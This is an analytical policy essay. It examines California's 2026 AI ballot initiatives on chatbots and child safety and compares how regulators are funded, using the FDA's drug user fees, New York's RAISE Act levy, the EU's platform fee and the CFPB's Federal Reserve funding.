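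Each draft also contained a clause that would cancel the other measure if both passed and the other got fewer votes. If 55% of voters had approved the Common Sense measure and 58% had approved OpenAI's, the ban would not have taken effect even though a majority had voted for it. A company that fears a strict initiative can easily use this method to block it, because its own measure only has to sound protective and get more votes. CalMatters reported that critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative.

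The vote never happened, because the two sponsors announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media wrote the measure, according to its own announcement (2026), and OpenAI planned to give at least $10 million, according to two unnamed people in a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Common Sense gave up the smartphone ban, the ban on chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, and the clause that would have let families sue.

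The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* would have made companies estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and pay for independent audits. It defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, so a chatbot that drove a child into a deep depression would not have counted as causing severe harm unless the child was also physically hurt. Only the attorney general could have enforced the duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct.

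### The objection that the measure would lock in weak rules

Eight advocates for children and for regulation of technology companies criticized the measure in a letter to legislators on 4 February (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). They objected to its narrow definition of harm, the secrecy of the audit reports and the limits on lawsuits. One clause said that the measure did not stop a child from suing under other state laws "in an individual capacity", which the advocates interpreted as a bar on class actions. The clause did not forbid class actions outright, but a company's lawyers could have used it to argue that they were barred.

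Their last objection was that the legislature could have amended the measure only by a two-thirds vote of each house, and only with amendments that were "consistent with and further the purposes" of the measure. They predicted in the letter that this phrase would lead to extensive litigation. John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, feared that legislators couldn't come back in a year or two to deal with new dangers, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He was also puzzled that Common Sense had made its concessions before bargaining with legislators began. Campaigners usually propose something very strong and bargain down from it, as Mactaggart did in 2018.

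Common Sense Media did not answer these points directly, but said the measure would be the country's strongest youth AI safety law, whether voters or legislators passed it. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had presented the merger as strategy, and said he would use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted.

The measure was an ordinary initiative statute. Its text amends a chapter of the Business and Professions Code and lets the legislature make further amendments. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* also describes it as a change to state law, and LAist gives the lower signature requirement that applies to statutes. CalMatters mistakenly reported that it would amend the state constitution, which would have required 874,641 signatures and meant that later changes had to go back to voters. Some of the alarm about amendments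 came from this mistake, and Senator Steve Padilla, the author of SB 243, criticised the measure on that basis.

The lock-in objection is still a good one, but the purpose clause could have caused more trouble than the two-thirds vote. The state Senate approved the final chatbot bill later that year by 39 votes to 0, well above the two-thirds mark of 27. One of the measure's declared purposes, however, was to have the attorney general enforce its requirements. If legislators had later given families a right to sue, a company could have argued that they were departing from that purpose. Proposition 24's purpose clause is less open to this argument because it states its aim much more broadly.

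### What the legislature passed instead

Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold in February. In March a coalition was still asking OpenAI to withdraw it, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the request. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and a third legislator, Buffy Wicks, then used the measure's framework as the starting point for new bills.

Business groups welcomed the move from the ballot to the legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from an industry coalition, opposed the bill unless it was amended, but praised it for keeping the subject in the legislature "where it belongs". *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September with OpenAI's support. The law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine,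 a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

| Text | Chatbots for minors | Who could sue over violations | Votes needed to amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Banned if foreseeably capable of listed harms | Attorney general, harmed children | Simple majority |
| Common Sense Media's draft | Certain chatbots banned | Harmed children and their parents, among others | Simple majority |
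| OpenAI's draft | Allowed, with warnings and a suicide protocol | Much as under SB 243 | Two-thirds |
| Merged measure | Allowed, with safeguards and parental controls | Attorney general only, for the new duties | Two-thirds, only to further its purposes |
| SB 1119 (law) | Allowed, with time limits and safeguards | Public prosecutors, harmed children | Simple majority |

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) replaced the vetoed ban, AB 1064. It lets companies offer chatbots to children but requires them to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm and simulating romantic interest. A company whose chatbot fails once can defend itself by showing that it took proper care, which AB 1064 would not have allowed. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day.

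SB 1119 is stronger than the merged measure on liability. It covers severe psychological harm, lets harmed children sue for their actual damages, and sets penalties of up to $5,000 per child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations.

The merged measure was tougher on audits than SB 1119. It would have required one every year and sent the full report to the attorney general, although the first audit could not happen until the attorney general wrote rules for auditors. SB 1119 requires the first audit by January 2029 and another every two years, and it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million until 2032. The attorney general gets only a summary unless there is cause to request the full report. Both texts keep full reports from the public.

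The bill had been stricter in the summer. According to the versions on CalMatters' legislative site, late amendments removed a general duty to ensure that chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors, an explicit right to punitive damages, and the automatic filing of full audit reports. These changes suited the industry, but lobbyists do not account for all of the softening. Oakland Privacy, a group that wanted the bill strengthened, had also recommended audits every two years instead of every year.

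The ballot threat's effect is also hard to judge. Newsom promised a new bill before anyone had filed an initiative, so California might well have passed a chatbot law in 2026 anyway. The initiative probably affected the law's contents more than the decision to legislate. Most of the law's duties start in July 2027, so it has not yet had a chance to change what companies do.

### Oldham's AI Safety Commission

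Oldham's main measure concerned advanced AI in general. According to the official summary in the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), it would have created a state agency with seven appointed members, who would need specified expertise. Each regulated company would have had to submit a safety plan covering several kinds of harm, including job losses and loss of human control over AI, and notify the agency before expanding its systems' capabilities. The agency could have limited the expansion if it found the plan inadequate.

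Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* adds that the commission could have licensed capabilities, audited companies and imposed civil penalties. State analysts expected it to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies it regulated would generally have covered through registration fees, annual assessments and penalties. His second measure would have created another commission, inside the state Department of Justice, to approve companies' plans for keeping their promises to serve humanity.

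The AI Safety Commission would have had real power to slow AI development, but almost all of that power depended on its members' discretion. They would have had to judge what counted as "inadequate" and when an update to a model expanded its capabilities, so companies would have had strong reason to fight over who got the seven seats.

That fight never started. OpenAI looked into Oldham's background and filed a complaint with the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator, asking it to investigate his connections to the technology industry. SFist, a San Francisco news site, summarises the allegations and Oldham's reply, drawing on reports in Politico and the New York Post. Oldham's stepsister was a senior employee of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. His mother was friends with, and had once invested with, Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark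 case against OpenAI. OpenAI also questioned whether Oldham had links to the group behind the initiative on its nonprofit status.

Oldham said that his stepsister's job was a coincidence and that they had not been close for 20 years. He said he had met Ravine only a few times, a decade earlier, and had never heard of the other group. Oldham, who had worked for his family's boat charter business, said he wrote both measures himself, with chatbots helping on the legal points, and meant them only to raise awareness. Anthropic said it had no connection with the measures and opposed them.

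The family ties were real, but they are weak evidence of a secret campaign by a competitor. A competitor trying to hurt OpenAI through the ballot would presumably have hired a lawyer to draft the measure and paid for signatures, and according to Oldham, nobody did either.

Oldham withdrew the AI Safety Commission measure on 26 February, according to Ballotpedia, three weeks after the state cleared him to collect signatures. He blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". The complaint had not yet led to any finding against him. OpenAI was entitled to ask who was behind a measure that could have restricted its business, and voters would have wanted to know too. But the episode suggests that an initiative needs a sponsor who can withstand attacks, like Mactaggart, whose fortune let him ignore the companies' hostility.

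### The campaign over OpenAI's nonprofit status

Poornima Ramarao and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity filed the fifth initiative. Ramarao's son, Suchir Balaji, had worked at OpenAI and died in November 2024. The measure would have created a board with the power to reverse a research charity's conversion into a for-profit company, including any conversion since January 2024. It would also have permanently tied the organisation's assets to their original charitable purpose.

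By then, OpenAI had reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed it to restructure, so the initiative would have let a new board reopen a settled decision. The initiative's sponsors were short of money, and their website carried an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other very rich people to pay for the campaign. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that compete with OpenAI, so a donation from either would have supported the suspicion that the measure was meant to hurt a competitor.

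### The odds and the price

Most California initiatives never reach the ballot. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) counts 2,152 initiatives submitted since the state introduced the process in 1911. About 19% collected enough signatures, and voters passed 35% of the 401 that reached the ballot. About 140 initiatives have therefore become law, or roughly 6.5% of those submitted.

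This figure is too pessimistic for a serious campaign. Anyone can file a measure without the means to collect signatures, and Oldham's two measures count as failures alongside those of well-funded groups. Mactaggart's first privacy initiative also counts as a failure, although he withdrew it in exchange for a law. The 35% figure is a better guide for a sponsor who can pay to qualify a measure.

Qualifying a measure has become expensive. In 2024, California campaigns spent an average of $15.08 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia. That is more than three times the roughly $4.45 that Mactaggart paid in 2018, when he spent $1.63 million on signatures. At the 2024 price, the 546,651 signatures required for a statute cost about $8.2 million. At the average success rate, a sponsor would have to qualify about three measures to win once, which would cost about $24 million before advertising.

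Sponsors also had little time to collect signatures. The state recommended submitting them by 17 April 2026, and supporters of the merged chatbot measure expected to start collecting in February, so they would have needed about 50,000 valid signatures a week. OpenAI could afford that, unlike most of its critics.

### Proposition 22 as a precedent

Companies had already used the initiative process to win an exemption from a state law. The 2019 law required many companies that relied on contractors to treat them as employees, with employee benefits. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart responded with Proposition 22, which exempted their drivers. CalMatters puts the companies' spending at $200 million, about 24 times what it would now cost to qualify a measure. Voters approved Proposition 22 in November 2020 with almost 59% of the vote.

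The companies also required a seven-eighths vote of each house to amend the measure, which the legislature could hardly ever reach. That is 35 of the 40 senators and 70 of the 80 Assembly members, so six senators can block a change that every other legislator supports. Any amendment must also further the measure's purpose. OpenAI's rule required only a two-thirds vote.

Drivers and a union challenged Proposition 22 in *Castellanos v. State of California*. A trial judge struck down the whole measure in 2021, but a state appeals court restored most of it in 2023. In July 2024, the California Supreme Court upheld it on the one question it agreed to hear, the legislature's power over workers' compensation, leaving the seven-eighths rule in place.

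The appeals court removed two clauses that extended the rule to related laws. One declared that any statute allowing an organisation to represent drivers over their pay or conditions was an amendment and so needed a seven-eighths vote. The court held that judges decide what amends an initiative, and that its sponsors cannot define this in advance. In 2025 the legislature passed a law that lets ride-hailing drivers unionise, which would have been much harder with that clause in force.

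An AI company could follow this example with a measure that set modest safety duties and made them very difficult to strengthen. The courts would probably stop the measure from restricting laws on related subjects, but in the earlier case they left the companies' main exemption and its supermajority requirement in place. The best protection would be to defeat the measure at the polls, though opponents would face a campaign budget like Uber's.

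### The votes on data centres

Voters did get to decide one AI issue in November 2026, data centres, though mostly outside California. They sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, and those 40 were spread over ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' complaints.

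As Stigler's reasoning would predict, people voted against the industry where they expected to bear the costs themselves. The result also shows that residents can succeed at the ballot without a rich sponsor, because a town measure needs far fewer signatures than a state one. But measures like these tend to appear where residents have already organised against a project, so the 41 places are a poor sample of the country. A developer that loses in one town can build in another, and none of the measures limited what companies may do with the models they train.

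People's complaints about water and electricity also don't show how they would vote on the safety of AI systems. Klaus and colleagues report that when pollsters asked Californians in the summer of 2025 about family members using AI for companionship, 46% were very or somewhat concerned and 43% were not. With opinion so evenly split, even a chatbot measure would have faced a close contest, and voters who are unsure about an initiative tend to vote no.

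## Regulators funded by industry fees: the US drug agency

A restraint that voters or legislators approve still needs an agency with enough money to enforce it. Oldham's proposed commission would have charged AI companies for most of its costs, making it less dependent on a yearly appropriation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve every new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States, has relied partly on fees from drug companies since 1992. The fees paid for much faster reviews, but they came with deadlines for the agency, and every five years it negotiates with the companies over how it will use the money.

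### Why Congress introduced the fees

By the late 1980s, a typical new drug took more than 12 years to get from first synthesis to approval, including 2.6 years of FDA review. The economists Grabowski and Wang explain in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* why the agency had little reason to hurry. Everyone can see the mistake when officials approve a dangerous drug, but when they delay a good one, the patients it would have helped may never find out. AIDS activists made the harm from delays visible in the 1980s, and the FDA created faster procedures for life-threatening diseases.

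Congress extended the faster pace to all new drugs with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. Companies would pay a fee with each application, and the FDA could spend the money only on reviewing new drugs. In exchange, the agency agreed to complete 90% of priority reviews, for drugs likely to be a significant advance, within six months. The target for standard reviews was 90% within 12 months, which a later renewal cut to ten.

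The FDA can meet its deadline for deciding on a drug by either approving or rejecting it, and the company doesn't get its fee back if the drug is rejected.

The fee for an application with clinical data rose from $573,500 in fiscal 2004 to $4.3 million in fiscal 2025, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Companies also pay an annual program fee of just over $400,000 for each approved product. Under the law since 2018, these annual fees are meant to supply 80% of the money and application fees 20%. The law also fixes the total before the FDA calculates individual fees, so the agency can't increase its income by approving more drugs.

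Congress wanted the fees to add to its own funding, not replace it, so the act lets the FDA collect them only if the appropriation stays above a minimum. Even so, *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) reports that fees made up over 70% of the agency's budget for human drugs in fiscal 2025. Across the whole FDA, which also oversees food, the figure is about half. The minimum did not prevent the drug program from becoming dependent on fees, because the fees could grow much faster than the minimum.

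### The talks before each renewal

The FDA's power to charge these fees expires every five years. BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a paper by the biotechnology industry's trade association, lists six renewals between 1997 and 2022. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a commitment letter that sets out the agency's performance goals and how it will use the money. Congress makes the final decision, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out, and can change the terms. But changing them is risky because Congress receives a deal that both sides have already accepted, shortly before the power to charge fees expires.

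The FDA negotiates with industry in private, although it publishes minutes. Since 2003 it has also had to hold separate meetings with patients, consumer groups and other members of the public. For the current renewal, the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, many of them in small groups on finance or manufacturing, but only three with other stakeholders.

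Ziaks and colleagues at Yale studied the minutes of 22 public meetings held for the previous three renewals. For the most recent renewal, they also searched the websites of the people and organisations that attended for financial, leadership or collaborative relationships with drug companies. They found such ties for 45 of 54 attendees, or 83%. Patient and disease groups made up more than half of the registered organisations. Only one insurer or other body that pays for drugs attended any of the three rounds.

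A patient group with a tie of this kind does not necessarily speak for the industry. People with a fatal disease may want quicker approvals whoever funds their charity, and the study counted research collaborations as ties, as well as donations. Ziaks and colleagues also had only brief minutes to work from, so they couldn't trace whether anything that attendees said affected the deal. Still, the meetings are supposed to bring in views from outside the industry, and Ziaks and colleagues suggest that the FDA should help more people without industry ties to take part. The most common topic was regulatory flexibility, which came up in 18 of the 22 meetings, while monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale came up in 14.

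The fees also help pay for Sentinel, the FDA's system for detecting problems with drugs after approval. The agency's list of negotiating sessions includes several on Sentinel's funding and one, in December 2025, on an industry counterproposal to the FDA's safety commitments. Renewal has let the agency add safety work to a program that began as a way to speed up drug reviews, but it has to negotiate the amount with the companies whose drugs it monitors.

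The current round of fee negotiations is nearly over. Technical talks had ended by mid-May 2026, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026), and the FDA released a proposed letter in August. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* says the final version must reach Congress by 15 January 2027. Without a new law, the FDA's power to charge fees ends on 30 September 2027.

Industry wants that law passed. BIO supports the deal, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that a lapse could lengthen reviews and delay access to treatments. The Chamber also complains that the FDA too often rejects applications that it later approves.

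Two features of the proposal show that the talks don't always push towards more speed or more money. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the agency could extend a deadline once at its own discretion, which would give reviewers more time when they run short. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the proposal as the first deal in thirty years to get shorter and cheaper and to involve less hiring. An agency that relies on negotiated fees can avoid a hostile appropriations committee and still end up with a smaller budget. Politicians also still influence the fees. Al-Faruque (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reported that a set of "America First" fee incentives for drug development was one of the main issues in this round.

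### Faster reviews

The act sped up the FDA's reviews. Grabowski and Wang cite a study by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues, which found that average review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. Reviews were already getting shorter before the act, so Berndt's team used a regression to separate its effect from the earlier trend. They attributed about two-thirds of the ten-month fall to the act.

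The Chamber gives the act more credit, calling faster reviews a direct result of PDUFA. It says the average review took over 29 months in 1992, while the median today is 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. It also says that 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first in 1992, while about 70% now get their first approval in the United States. The Chamber is right about the direction of change, but its letter compares an average with a median and does not account for the earlier trend.

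Both of today's medians match the FDA's deadlines. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the clock now starts after a 60-day filing period, so the ten-month and six-month targets fall 12 and eight months after a company applies. Reviewers evidently take all the time the deadline allows, which raises the question of what happens to a drug if they still have doubts as the deadline approaches.

### Whether deadlines let unsafe drugs through

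*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline with drugs that it approved at any other time. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. These drugs were also more likely to receive a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, after they went on sale.

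Safety withdrawals are rare, so moving even a few drugs from one group to the other could change the first figure considerably. FDA officials disputed the study's data in a letter to the same journal later that year. In a 2012 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Carpenter and three colleagues again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The pile-up is well established, but the size of any added risk remains uncertain.

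The pattern could also arise if reviewers approve easy cases early and spend all the available time on difficult ones. Risky drugs would then be concentrated near the deadline even if the deadline didn't make reviews worse. This can't be ruled out, but the comparison group contained drugs approved after a missed deadline, which should include some of the most difficult cases.

Studies of all new drugs together have mostly been reassuring. Berndt and colleagues found that the share of new drugs withdrawn from the market was the same before and after 1992, and the FDA and a research centre at Tufts University found similar results. Grabowski and Wang studied drugs launched between 1992 and 2002, counting reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalisations and deaths, from each drug's launch year and the following two years. They adjusted for how novel the drug was, how widely doctors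 used it and how long it had already been available in other countries. More novel drugs had more serious events, as did drugs that reached the United States soon after other countries, but the length of the FDA's review made no difference.

Mary Olson, an economist, had found the opposite for the early 1990s, when shorter reviews were associated with a higher number of serious reactions. Her study and Grabowski and Wang's both relied on reports that doctors and others file voluntarily, which miss many reactions. A count that stops after two years also misses harms that take longer to appear.

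Carpenter's result is compatible with the reassuring ones. Fees gave the FDA more staff, and companies were testing new drugs on more patients than before, both of which should have improved the average review. Deadlines could still have made some decisions worse when reviewers ran out of time, and an average over all drugs would then show little change. If so, other regulators should accept fees but be careful about deadlines.

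### Work that has no deadline

The review deadlines may have done more damage to work they don't cover. Under a procedure called accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence, such as slower tumour growth, if the company then runs a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) draws on interviews with 23 senior FDA officials to explain why these trials so often come late. One official said that promising new therapies get the attention. The deadlines apply to applications, so reviewers who have just finished one move on to the next, and the design of the follow-up trial has to wait.

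The FDA approved gemtuzumab, a leukaemia drug, in May 2000 and left the company to design the trial meant to confirm its benefit, which didn't begin until 2004. Researchers stopped the trial early because the drug showed no benefit and some patients had died from its toxicity. The company withdrew the drug in 2010, ten years after approval. A lower dose later proved effective, and the FDA approved it in 2017.

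Herder proposes stopping the review clock for accelerated approvals until the company and the agency have agreed on the follow-up trial. A company that wanted a quick decision would then have a reason to agree on the trial first.

Interviews can show how officials explain their priorities, but not how different those priorities would be without fees. The officials also described another cause, fear of a fight with companies and patients, after the FDA's attempt to withdraw approval of the drug bevacizumab for breast cancer led to a bitter public hearing. And not every sign of leniency at the FDA comes from its funding. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that the average number of trials behind each new approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. The fees had existed for 24 years by 2016, so they are unlikely to explain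 such a recent decline, and the study does not identify a cause.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the FDA is at most a case of weak capture. The industry openly bargains for faster reviews and gets them, but so do patients, and earlier access to a good drug is a real public benefit. Few people would be better off with no drug regulator. A funding deal that rewarded the regulator for speed would be worse for an AI restraint, because the restraint's purpose may be to slow companies down.

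### Which features of a fee create dependence

Several features of the FDA's funding arrangement could change without giving up industry money, so it is too broad to treat the agency's experience as a warning against letting companies pay for their own regulator, as people often do.

The power to charge fees matters more than the payment. A regulator whose fees continue until the legislature repeals them has little to fear from a stalemate. The FDA would lose most of its drug-review money if talks over renewing its fees stalled, so it can't easily walk away from them. Companies can't either, because they need reviewers to get new products to market. That mutual need explains why the industry lobbies for renewal, and it would be missing from most AI laws. If a law only requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, they lose nothing when the regulator runs out of money,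 and an expiry date on its fees would give them a chance to let that happen.

An expiry date helps by forcing legislators to review the program regularly, and the FDA used renewals to add money for safety monitoring. But a legislature can require a public review every five years without making the agency's income depend on the outcome.

A regulator can also become dependent on companies by negotiating its total budget with them, because they can ask for something in return. At the FDA, they have asked for performance goals. Companies have much less to bargain with if a statute simply tells the regulator to recover its costs. A regulator with an unlimited claim on companies' money may waste it, but a cap set in law or an independent audit of its costs would address that risk better than a negotiation.

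A legislature could charge fees without setting goals for speed, or attach the same goals to tax funding. The goals matter here because they are measurable. An agency that must report its punctuality every year to the people who pay for it will tend to protect its punctuality before the quality of its decisions, which mostly can't be measured.

The last feature is whether a payment buys a decision, and this is where a user fee and a levy differ most.

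### The same budget under a user fee and a levy

Suppose a regulator reviews AI models before release and needs $100 million a year. It spends $60 million on fixed costs, such as its laboratory, permanent staff and monitoring of released models, and $40 million on reviewing 50 applications at $800,000 each. One company submits 15 of the applications and has 30% of the industry's sales. It objects to a new safety test and threatens to submit nothing for a year unless the regulator drops the test.

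Companies would pay a user fee of $2 million for each application. Under a levy, every company would pay in proportion to its sales, whether or not it applied. In an ordinary year, the large company would pay $30 million under either system.

| If the company submits nothing | User fee | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's income | $70 million | $100 million |
| Fixed costs | $60 million | $60 million |
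| Cost of reviewing the other 35 applications | $28 million | $28 million |
| Result | $18 million short | $12 million left over |

If the company boycotted a regulator funded by user fees, the regulator would have to lay off staff or raise the fee for everyone else by about a quarter. If a levy funded the regulator instead, the company would still pay $30 million and get nothing for it, and the regulator would have spare money and less work.

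The threat might be a bluff, because a company that withholds its products loses sales. It is most believable where the market is small and the company can launch elsewhere first. A US state or a medium-sized country would have more reason to worry than the United States as a whole.

The FDA's fees are much less exposed to a boycott than the term "user fee" suggests. If the regulator in the example raised 80% of its money from annual charges on existing products and 20% from applications, as the FDA does, the boycott would cost it only $6 million, leaving $94 million to cover $88 million of costs. A single drug company therefore can't do much to the FDA by withholding applications. The agency depends on the industry as a whole, because of the five-year deal.

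A levy takes away the power of one large company acting alone, and it breaks the connection between a particular payment and a particular decision. It does not protect against collective pressure, because the companies can still ask the legislature to lower the rate, and they will probably agree on this more readily than on anything else. US bank supervisors also charge the institutions they oversee.

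### New York's levy on AI developers

New York has chosen a levy for its AI law. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive safety incident reports and can write rules. The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

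The department must charge these developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. The charge has no expiry date or fixed ceiling, and it comes with no speed targets because the office doesn't approve models. The act thus avoids the FDA's problems, partly by giving the office a much weaker role.

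The text doesn't say what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers qualify. Equal shares would be $2 million each, which is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.004% for one that earns $50 billion. Shares based on revenue would avoid favouring the largest companies. The department can set the formula in its rules, which gives developers a reason to lobby it, but the total they owe would be the same under any formula.

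The penalties are also light. The act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one. Davis Polk reads the daily penalty as applying to late payment too, but the New York State Senate's published text ties it to the statement and lists a separate amount for unpaid charges, "an amount equal to the assessments owed". If that reading is right, a developer that refused to pay might risk little more than having to pay later. The ban on operating without payment is the stronger threat, if the state is willing to enforce it against a company whose products millions of New Yorkers use.

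A more serious limit comes from New York's constitution, which forbids spending state money without an appropriation, even when the money came from a levy. Legislators can therefore still keep the office small by limiting what it may spend. Because of the levy, however, they can't justify cuts as saving taxpayers money, and the office doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for funds.

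### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Union has charged technology companies in a similar way since 2023. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, such as assessing the risks their services create. The European Commission supervises them and recovers its estimated costs through an annual fee. Each company's share depends mainly on its number of users, and no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

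Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for both in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* and *TikTok Technology v Commission*. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual decisions setting each company's fee. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. It annulled the decisions but kept their effects in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

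The companies won on procedural grounds, and the rulings did not overturn the principle of charging them. The case shows that a levy moves the dispute from the size of the regulator's budget to the formula for dividing it, and that a regulator is safer if the legislature writes that formula into the law. New York's "pro rata shares" are undefined, which could lead to the same kind of lawsuit.

The cap is 0.05% of net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, and either the others cover its share or the Commission collects too little. Meta complained about this. The flaw would matter more for AI, because a developer can have billions of dollars in revenue and still lose money by spending so much on computing power. A cap based on revenue would keep such a company paying.

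| | US drug fees | New York's AI levy | EU platform fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the total | Congress, after talks between the FDA and industry | State department, to cover its costs, within the legislature's appropriation | Commission, to cover its costs, subject to the cap |
| Does payment buy a decision? | Partly, through application fees | No | No |
| Does the power to charge expire? | Every five years | No | No |
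| Do speed targets come with it? | Yes | No | No |

Both technology levies also depend on far fewer companies than the drug fees do. If five developers each pay a fifth of a regulator's budget and one refuses to pay, or wins a refund in court, the regulator loses as much money as it would from a boycott under a user fee. A reserve worth a year's spending would let the regulator keep operating during such a dispute, as would a rule that companies must pay before they sue.

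## A regulator funded outside the annual budget: the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau regulates mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and most other consumer finance in the United States. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main legislative response to the financial crisis. The Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, up to a cap set by a formula, and charges companies no fees or levies. Congress also gave it a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

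When it was created, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was among the US regulators best protected from politicians and the companies that lobby them. By late 2026, its director had lost job security, Congress had cut its maximum funding almost in half, and its leaders had tried to cut most of its staff.

### Why the money comes from the Federal Reserve

In its report on the 2010 bill, the Senate Banking Committee justified the arrangement by pointing to the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. The companies paid for their own supervision, but the office could spend only what Congress allowed each year, and Fannie and Freddie were very good at lobbying Congress. The committee concluded that pressure through the budget had made the office less effective. The government had to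 rescue both companies in September 2008.

Banks could have used the same method against a consumer regulator. A 15% cut deep inside a spending bill attracts far less attention than a vote to abolish the agency. When a permanent formula sets the agency's funding, opponents have to pass a law changing the formula to cut it.

The Fed was a convenient source because it lives on interest from the bonds it holds and never asks Congress for money. In profitable years it passes its surplus to the Treasury, so taxpayers still bear the Bureau's cost indirectly. The original formula was:

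Maximum for the year = 12% × the Fed's operating expenses in 2009 × growth in government workers' pay

The Fed's operating expenses in 2009 were about $4.98 billion. The limit on its transfers to the Bureau was therefore about $598 million in fiscal 2013, the first year it was set at the full 12% of those expenses. Adjustments for pay growth had raised the limit to $823 million by fiscal 2025. The director decides how much the Bureau reasonably needs within this limit, and the Fed must transfer that amount.

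Raising a regulator's budget in line with pay suits an industry that grows slowly, but it would suit AI badly. A budget that grows 3% a year is only 16% larger after five years, while a leading AI developer's revenue can multiply several times in that period.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) shows what might have happened to the Bureau without the formula. Dodd-Frank gave the CFTC a big new task too, overseeing swaps, a type of financial contract that had spread losses in 2008. But it left the CFTC dependent on appropriations. For fiscal 2012, President Obama asked for $308 million for the CFTC, and Congress granted $205 million. The Bureau could draw up to $548 million that year, when its rate was still 11%. House Republicans wanted to limit it to $200 million, but they couldn't get the Senate and the president to agree, so the formula stayed in force.

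An agency funded by a formula keeps its money when politicians disagree, while one that relies on appropriations has to accept whatever compromise they reach. The CFTC still finished most of its swaps rules within about three years despite its smaller budget. The lack of money probably did more harm to routine supervision, which needs more people than rulemaking does.

### What the Bureau did with its independence

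The Bureau's cases and inspections produced over $21 billion in relief for consumers, according to *With few legislative days remaining, Republicans in Congress attack consumer protections* (Feltner, 2026), an article for an advocacy group that supports the Bureau. About $19 billion came from enforcement and $1.7 billion from supervision. These are the Bureau's own figures, and they include cancelled debts and reduced loan balances as well as cash. Some borrowers would never have repaid those debts, so the real benefit was smaller, though still large for an agency with a budget below $1 billion a year. In one 2022 case, the bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $2 billion to customers and a $1.7 billion penalty.

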